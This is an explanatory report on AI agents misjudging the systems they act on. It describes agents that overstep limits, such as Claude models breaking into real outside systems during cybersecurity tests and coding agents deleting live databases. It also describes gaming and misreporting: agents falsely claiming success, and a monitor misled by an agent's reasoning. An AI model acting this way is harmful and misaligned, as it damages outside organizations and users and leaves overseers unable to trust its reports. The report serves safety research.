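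Some researchers nevertheless treat reversibility as a fixed property of a tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into reversibility classes and treats the resulting ratio for a task as determined by its tools and known before work begins. The Git test is a counterexample, since the tool stayed the same while a colleague's commit changed what the undo would do. An agent's correct assurance that it can undo its commit may become false within five minutes. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky tool calls, includes for comparison a language model critic that sees only a tool's name and arguments and must answer "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". Those inputs do not show whether anyone has made a later change or already read the data.

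Reversibility is hard for people to judge as well. Waghmare and Sufi maintain a register that rates 536 tools on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the register, and 67 were more pessimistic. An AI system had helped draft the register and proposed most of Sufi's ratings, so the comparison does not show which set is right. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

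Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 31% of these cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved data or secrets that could not be fully recovered. In 68% of the cases that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People seldom post about files they quickly restored, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents is probably lower.

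### Can agents predict what a command will do?

An agent might make up for an incomplete model by working out what each command will do before running it. Zhong and colleagues tested four coding agents on 11 routine jobs, such as running a formatter or cleaning up build files, in which the command also destroyed something the user needed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and in eight of the 11 jobs the agent could have read everything the command would do. Claude Code and Copilot each did damage in 10 jobs. In the remaining job, Claude Code took a compiled program apart and asked the user before going on. Gemini did damage in nine jobs and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked permission to leave its restricted workspace, but the request showed only the command, so it would not have helped a user see the danger.

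Wu and colleagues expanded this set of jobs to 102 and gave each one a harmless twin, with the same request and the same command but a tool that did nothing destructive. A second model decided whether each command could run. When it received only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous jobs still ended in harm. When it also had to predict the command's effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the share of blocked twins stayed at 61.8%. When the model instead received a report of what the command had done in a disposable copy of the workspace, it blocked only one of the 102 twins (1.0%), and harm was 7.8%.

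Predicting the effects therefore made the model more cautious without making it better at recognizing harmless commands. The earlier calculation assumed false alarms on 5% of harmless actions, but here the rate was about 62%. An engineer who gets that many warnings will probably stop reading them. Where possible, a trial run avoids this problem, but it shows only what happens inside the copy. Wu and colleagues had to disconnect the copy from the network because a message can't be recalled once it leaves the machine, so a trial run like theirs would not reveal whether a cloud provider deletes backups along with a volume.

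Seeing the effects was not always enough either. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code a file system that listed the changes after each command and could reverse them. It noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 jobs. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment, so it had a correct model of the files but was wrong about what the user wanted to keep.

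### Completing the task and doing harm

An agent can make this second kind of mistake even when it completes its task. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent completes a task and does harm along the way. They started from 200 ordinary command-line tasks that already had automatic success tests. One model slightly reworded a task, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a hidden test for a harm that the user had not asked for. Another model then attempted the task. If it succeeded and also did the harm, the task became a candidate. Otherwise, the first model tried again, up to five times in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that two judging models scored highest.

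In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another and renumbers the lines. The altered wording adds that running the script twice should not append the same material again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after the merge. The script works, but the user loses the contents of a file that nobody asked the agent to change.

Chen and colleagues tested the 150 tasks on four agents that had not been used to build them. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but they completed only 37.0% without causing the designated harm and 58.2% while causing it (the figures are rounded). The rate of this "harmful success" ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In these cases, an agent that said its work was complete and harmless would have been right only about the completion.

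A task entered the collection only if a weaker agent had already done harm on it, so these percentages do not describe ordinary work. Some of the tests may also be faulty, since people who examined 25 of the 150 tasks judged 21 to be valid. The collection does establish that the stronger agents often did the same harm as the weaker ones, but it does not record what the agents believed or told the user. The agent that emptied the source file wrote the line that did it, so it presumably knew the file would end up empty. If it thought the user would not mind, it could still have called the script safe in good faith.

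Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, used a similar search on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They wrote 361 altered instructions based on 66 harmless tasks, and had a model revise each one up to ten times or until the agent did something unsafe. A check at each round rejected unrealistic wording and open requests for harm. For two of the agents, they kept only tasks whose original wording had led to no harm in repeated trials. Claude 4.5 Haiku still caused harm on up to 72.5% of the altered instructions for operating-system tasks and 60.8% for tasks that involved several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. Human reviewers confirmed about four-fifths of the automatic harm verdicts they checked. Jones and colleagues also gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven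 other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of these led to harm at least once.

These rates also come from a deliberate search for failures, and they are only partly relevant to honest error. Jones and colleagues count only harm that the agent worked toward after misreading the user's intention. In their main example, a user wants an account with limited access, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine because it thinks this is part of the job. That agent could sincerely report that it had done what the user asked. But the study excludes what it calls general mistakes, in which an agent understands what the user wants and then slips, for example by clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". It would probably also exclude the error of the agent that deleted the cloud volume, because that agent understood the engineer but was wrong about the storage.

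Jones and colleagues leave such mistakes out partly because they expect more capable agents to make fewer of them. That is reasonable for a misplaced click, but less convincing for a backup whose location no tool reports, because even a very capable agent would have to realize that the location mattered and then find it.

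## What happened when deployed agents misjudged the systems they were acting on?

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into outsiders' computers and deleted live databases because they misjudged the systems they were acting on. The best-documented incidents occurred in Anthropic's safety tests, in which models reached real systems by mistake. The others happened to people using coding agents for ordinary work.

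### Real systems in a supposed simulation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The paper covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained unauthorized access to the real systems of an outside organization. Anthropic groups the six into three incidents, each with a different model and a different victim.

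The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. An Irregular spokesperson said the company was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

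On September 9, Anthropic published a longer analysis that added a fourth incident and retracted part of the July account. The details below come from both accounts.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July account, wrongly believed that a real company's website was part of the exercise. Its assigned target was a fictional company, and when it failed to find the flag there, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the site was real and had 433 real users, but it went on to copy user records and delete an account, harming the company and its users. The model had inferred permission from the similar name and from being able to reach the site, and it could have noticed that nobody had given it permission. All four runs of this exercise ended in an attack on the same company. When Anthropic re-ran key moments of the transcript,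 the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the re-runs.

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything it could reach was simulated. On that basis, it published a malicious package on the real PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Through one of them, the model got into the live database of a security company it had not known existed, and that company was harmed the most.

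The model had plenty of evidence that it was acting on real systems. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof of staging. When automated scanners began to install the package, it assumed they were scripted actors. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly took new evidence as a sign of real systems in about 1% of its actions.

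The model's assurances also became firmer as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

The third model, an internal research model, believed it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. After its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours, the model searched the surrounding network, mistook real machines unrelated to the exercise for those of rival contestants, and broke into some of them. Before one step that involved outside cloud infrastructure, it wrote that the action was harmless and reversible. This model had at least tested whether the internet was real, and the evidence was mixed, since some replies came back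 implausibly fast. But separate copies of the model judged that 66% of what it had found pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had read only 31% that way. It eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped, but it had already downloaded files from an organization outside the exercise.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that believed machines near its target belonged to the exercise. After accidentally cutting off the target, the model tried to abandon the task, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command for giving up, and seven further attempts also failed. The model then broke into an outsider's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private details. At one point it had written that machines like this were probably not part of its challenge, but it never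 followed that up.

### Was the false belief to blame?

In July, Anthropic concluded that whether an action is aligned (fits what the developers and users want) or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. For example, breaking into a server is the assigned task in an exercise but does real damage anywhere else. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goal, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It noted that only the newest model had stopped when it recognized a real target, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

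The newest model's good behavior may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model's transcript from about the point where it had recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

In the September analysis, Anthropic also withdrew its confident account of what the models had believed. It regretted relying on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and now saw two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task). Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

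If a false belief caused an action, correcting the belief should stop the action. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and re-running the models from the edited point. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. The model acted on the site in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the company's system that forbade access cut this to 23%, mostly cases in which the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a false belief about permission.

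In re-runs where Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off every time. It never did when the statement was that the environment was simulated. In another set of re-runs, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. In re-runs from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the network was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of re-runs to 88%. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence, so either it was not relying on a belief that the target was simulated, or it needed very little of that belief to proceed. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public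 internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs.

In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the institute repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no part in the test. The model often acknowledged that it could do harm, and continued. In Anthropic's re-runs, one clear sentence had mostly been enough to correct the model, so how well correction works may depend on the situation,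 even with the same model.

The false claim about a simulation also misled a monitor, a second AI model that Anthropic used to check the Mythos 5 transcript for dangerous behavior. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

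All of this comes from Anthropic, the company that trained the models. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the initial term is eight weeks and that METR will have broad access to transcripts and staff. METR has since published two pieces of work on Anthropic, but neither is that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The other, from November 5, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the incidents.

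### Three lost databases

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's database. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a problem with login credentials. It apparently believed that deleting a storage volume would fix the problem and affect only the staging copy. It deleted the volume on its own initiative, which erased the live database and backups. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) quotes a later message in which the agent said it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments.

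PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms, so the deletion also harmed those firms and their customers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an AI incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup before Railway restored the data.

Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, mostly criticized Railway. Chandler reports that he complained that Railway let an agent delete a volume without human confirmation and that its access tokens gave permission for every environment. Railway replied that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old interface. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions, but the old interface carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. An agent that relied on how deletion worked in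 the dashboard would therefore still have been wrong about the interface it was using.

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a new website on shared infrastructure. The agent created some duplicate resources by mistake and set out to remove them. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that a setup error on Grigorev's new laptop led the agent to treat the live systems as safe to delete. It erased DataTalks.Club's network, its services and a database with years of course data. The agent was working through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform can list planned changes before making them, and somebody who read that list carefully would probably have spotted the live database.

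Grigorev and his users bore the loss, but he upgraded his support plan with Amazon Web Services, which restored the data within 24 hours. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had treated Terraform's planning and deletion steps as something he could delegate, which removed the last safety check. As precautions, he made more backups, began testing every day that they could be restored, and switched on protection against deletion. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent. Anthropic had not answered Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared.

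Replit's coding agent made the opposite kind of false statement in July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out when it deleted a live database during a freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the data to an earlier state, would not work. The agent may have believed this, but it was wrong. Lemkin recovered the data himself, Fortune reported that month. Attempting a rollback would have revealed the error. Lemkin would have suffered far more harm if he had believed the agent and started again from nothing.

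Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up the answer or lacked information about its recovery options. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that with hindsight he would have challenged what the agent said about the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

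### What a confession is worth

After the losses at PocketOS and Replit, the users asked the agents to explain what they had done, and reporters presented the replies as admissions. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed. These replies may not accurately describe what the agents were thinking at the time.

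But the model writes each reply anew in response to the user's question, using all or part of the earlier transcript as background. The user already knows that something has gone badly wrong. The reply may be a fair reconstruction or the kind of apology that usually follows an accusation.

In Anthropic's experiments, models admitted to bias in reasoning that other models had done. Anthropic gave the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 transcripts of the incidents and asked, right after a harmful step that another model had taken, whether the reasoning had been biased. They said it had in nearly all of their answers. These answers were probably correct, but the models based them on the transcripts because they had no memory of the events.

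An agent's answers also depend on how a question is worded, and a user who asks only once, after the loss, has no other answers to compare. Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of its answers when asked whether it was authorized to enter the company's site. When Anthropic followed up by asking who exactly had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as private. In one exchange, Mythos 5 first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead given that chance, it replied that the 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and the real figure was 1–2% or less.

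In the PocketOS message, the agent said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands, but it had deleted the volume through Railway's interface, not with a git command. It may have been admitting to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it did.

Investigators can still use a confession to find facts to check. They can tell from the transcript whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it was guessing or felt sure. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, it asked its questions at many points before the end of each run, varied the wording, and compared the answers with what the model did next.

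### What the cases cannot show

None of these cases shows how often an agent working on a company's servers will misjudge them. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it was counting break-ins, so its count would leave out runs in which a model misjudged its surroundings and hurt nobody. The first search also missed a batch of runs that had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work other than security tests, and found nothing else as serious. AISI's nine runs in 43 come to 21%, about 5,000 times Anthropic's figure, but they cover only one model in one exercise.

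The three database losses don't show how often such losses occur, because the total number of tasks is unknown. Larger collections have the same problem. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI agents took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. This count combines honest mistakes with deception, and it can't be used to estimate frequency without the number of tasks that agents carried out in those months.

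Case reports also overrepresent large, visible losses. Crane, Grigorev and Lemkin each lost a whole database and wrote about it publicly. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's July account, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion and might never have known about it if Anthropic had not looked. Nobody writes a report when an agent correctly guesses that a deletion will affect only the test copy, even if it checked no more than the agent at PocketOS did.

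## How often do agents report success on work that has failed?

In 2026, several groups measured how often agents falsely report success, using many tasks whose outcomes they could check without relying on the agent. Their main figures range from 3% to more than 80%. The groups studied different agents and tasks, and they also calculated their percentages differently. Some counted false reports as a share of failed tasks, others as a share of all reports or of developers' complaints.

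### Four rates from the same robot tasks

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking three blocks or hanging a mug on a rack. Each agent wrote code to move the robot and judged the results from camera images and contact readings. The agent could end an attempt by reporting success or failure. A hidden program then checked the outcome in the simulation without telling the agent the result.

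Every agent made 75 attempts, three at each task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, completed the task in 55. Claude Opus 5 did so in 37 with a standard harness that Lyu and colleagues supplied, and in 34 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The table gives false claims of success as a share of four different totals.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, standard harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
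|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of all 75 attempts | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| Share of failed attempts | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| Share of failed attempts that ended with a claim | 18% | 48% | 48% |
| Share of all claims of success | 5% | 27% | 27% |

An engineer who can rely only on the agent's report needs the bottom row, which shows how often a report of success is false. That rate depends on both how often the agent fails and how it reports failure. GPT-6 Astra does well on it partly because it failed only 20 times. With so few failures, a 95% confidence interval for its 15% runs from about 5% to 36%, so the difference from Opus 5 could be due to chance.

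Many failed attempts ended without a claim because the agent had reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Across all nine agents, 146 failed attempts ended with a claim, and the agent claimed success in 74 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a weaker model, had 60 failures. It made an explicit claim in 37 attempts and falsely reported success in 19 of them, which is 51% of its claims but 32% of its failures.

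*RUIBench* (2026), another test of agents that control robots, reports much higher figures. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. The evidence of failure was often in images that the agent had already received. A separate AI judge that looked at only the final images recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The two benchmarks' results differ too widely for either to provide a general rate for current agents.

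### Customer service and personal apps

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each conversation, a language model played a customer who wanted, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase. A program then compared the final state of the system with what the task required. The agents failed this test in 1,730 conversations.

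Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A message with a phrase like "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a false success, and one with a phrase like "I cannot" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A person who read 200 of the unambiguous cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False successes made up 45% of the 393 failures in airline tasks and 47% of the 895 in retail, but only 3% of the 442 in telecom. Overall, 36% of failures were false successes and another 21% were ambiguous, so the true share could be as high as 56%.

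In telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This might explain the low rate, because a customer who can see that a phone still has no connection is unlikely to accept an assurance that it works. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one domain of this kind and it produced only 15 false successes. Fixing a phone also differs from changing a booking in other ways.

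The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the cases Advani inspected, the Qwen model reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. Agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which always wrote "success" when they finished, and runs that stopped without a status. Agents had reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far older than the models in the robot tests, so the figure is weak evidence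 about current agents.

The gap between the two benchmarks is much wider when false reports are measured as a share of all reports of success. The two AppWorld designs reported success 2,014 times, and 71% of those reports were false. In the customer-service tests, the share would be about 7% if every successful conversation ended with a claim of success. The older agents failed most of their tasks, so correct reports of success were uncommon.

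The share of false claims is also high when researchers design tasks to go wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports that four of six text-based agents declared completion in almost every altered task, and that 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message from the network, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

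In one individual's experiment, a browser agent never honestly reported failure in 160 runs, in which two models attempted four tasks 20 times each. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion in five others. But both models completed one of the tasks, a simple login, every time. When the experimenter ended the login session halfway through, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 further runs. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and four tasks are too few to support a general rate.

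### Why AI judges passed failed work

A company with thousands of conversations a day can't have people read them all, so it may use another AI model to judge whether each task was completed. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service conversations. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. No judge scored above 0.64 under any of the standard prompts, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the best score.

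Agents often end a conversation with the same sentence, such as "Your refund has been processed," whether or not they completed the task. The judges treated such sentences as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher in conversations that ended confidently than in those where the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. They correctly marked admitted failures as failures, but they also passed failures that the agent didn't admit.

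The agent's closing language does not fully explain the judges' errors. When Advani removed the last message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. The AppWorld runs had no closing message, only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, and the best judge still scored just 0.54. In those runs, the judges tended to give credit for long, complicated sequences of calls, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

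A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of earlier conversations, scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If staff could review only the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's alarms would be false, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so a current model might be a better judge.

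### False reports in real programming work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns, defined as problems that led the developer to correct the agent or object. After filtering, 16,118 breakdowns remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.58% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

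In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column.

The 22.58% is a share of visible complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false. Developers don't complain about false reports they miss or silently work around. The share also depends on how often they complain about other things.

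Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of breakdowns, but breakdowns became less frequent per developer message, so false reports may not have become more common. If, for example, breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand. A change in the mix of tools could also explain part of the rise in share. Misreporting made up 26.66% of breakdowns in command-line tools, compared with 20.36% in code editors, and command-line sessions were more common in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either.

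Researchers have to check reports themselves to find false ones that nobody complained about. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 reports from randomly selected sessions in one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 of these contained three or more such claims.

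This figure is not a rate of false success either, because a report can describe successful work and still get a number wrong. It can also contain a claim that the agent had too little evidence to make, even if the claim turns out to be true. Longer reports have more chances to contain an error. Yang and colleagues' detection results imply that roughly one in five of the individual claims they could settle was unfaithful, their term for false or unsupported.

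They categorized a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims, each of which the agent had admitted or corrected after a user challenged it. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the change to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
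| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live, based on a health check of the previous version. |

In the health-check case, an agent made a false report based on genuine evidence. It sent a fix to a company's production system, the one customers use, and received a result showing that the service was healthy. It reported that production was "deployed and healthy". But the result listed an older version of the code, and later checks found that this version was still running and the new one had not started. The service was healthy, and the backup in the invented cloud deletion example did exist, but neither fact supported the agent's conclusion. The user could have found the mistake by comparing the version in the result with the version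 of the fix.

After challenging a mistake like this, the user typically sent three messages before the problem was settled, and the agent spent about six minutes on it. Incomplete work can also hide other problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), runs in which an agent oversold incomplete work were 1.8 times as likely to miss a planted defect as runs in which it had touched every file.

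Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which instructs GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the transcript and look for the four kinds of error in the table. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, a combined score that gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight, FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the simpler request 80.42%.

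These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the model was newer and the task was different, so they do not show which change helped. FaithDetector also uses only the transcript. In the invented cloud deletion example, it might have flagged the agent's claim as unsupported, but it could not have checked where the backup was.

### A false report does not reveal what the agent believed

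All these studies compare what an agent reported with a record of what happened, such as a database, a simulation or a transcript. None establishes what the agent believed when it made the report. The agent in the health-check case had received a result that named the old version. It may have overlooked the name, never considered which version the result described, or noticed the problem and reported success anyway.

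Across all nine agents in the robot tests, Lyu and colleagues recorded 74 false claims of success but only two false claims of failure. This imbalance does not show that the agents were dishonest, because an honest agent could produce it too. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and report success, whereas one that wrongly thinks it has not finished will probably keep working, and may notice its mistake or run out of time before it reports anything.

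Agents' admissions of failure also do not show whether their false reports of success are sincere. An agent that admits only obvious failures may have missed the others and sincerely reported success, or it may be hiding them and admitting only what the user would discover anyway.

The most direct evidence of belief in these studies is the Qwen model's written reasoning, which reads as though the model had persuaded itself that the action had worked. But Anthropic came to regret relying on similar statements when it investigated its own models' break-ins. A better test would be to ask the agent neutral questions repeatedly before it writes its report, as Ren and colleagues do. Tang, Yang and Advani could not do this because they all worked from records of finished runs.

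## Why do agents miss their own errors when they check their work?

Agents often check their work and still report success when it has failed. A common reason is that the check depends on the same beliefs as the work. Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that keeps database backups for 30 days. The server makes a backup every hour, but the agent assumes it makes one a day and writes a script that keeps the newest 30. The agent tests the script on 40 dummy backups, finds that 30 remain, and reports that the script works. On the real server, the script will keep only 30 hours of backups.

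The test would have caught a slip, such as keeping 31 backups, but not the wrong assumption, because the agent used that assumption to decide what the right answer was. The agent can sincerely say that it tested the script and the test passed. The company will take this to mean that the script does what the company asked for, but the test compared the script only with the agent's understanding of the request.

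### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose that 30% of an agent's results are wrong and that its check misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause. Then 6% of all its results are wrong and pass the check (0.30 × 0.20). Suppose instead that half of the wrong results come from a misreading that the checker shares. The check misses all of these, which are 15% of all results, and 20% of the other errors, which adds 3%. Then 18% of the results are wrong and pass, three times as many as in the first case.

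Running the check again helps much less than one might expect. If e is the share of results that are wrong, s the share of errors that the checker shares, m the share of the other errors that each check misses, and k the number of checks, then

wrong and passed = e · [s + (1 − s) · mᵏ]

The table uses the same figures and assumes that repeated checks miss the unshared errors independently of one another.

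| Number of checks | Wrong and passed, no shared errors | Wrong and passed, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 6% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 15.1% |

The figure in the right-hand column stays above 15% however often the agent repeats the check. A developer could also overlook the problem when testing the check. If she plants slips in correct code and the agent catches 80% of them, she may expect 6% of results to be wrong but pass the check. But the agent does not share the planted errors, so her test measures only m.

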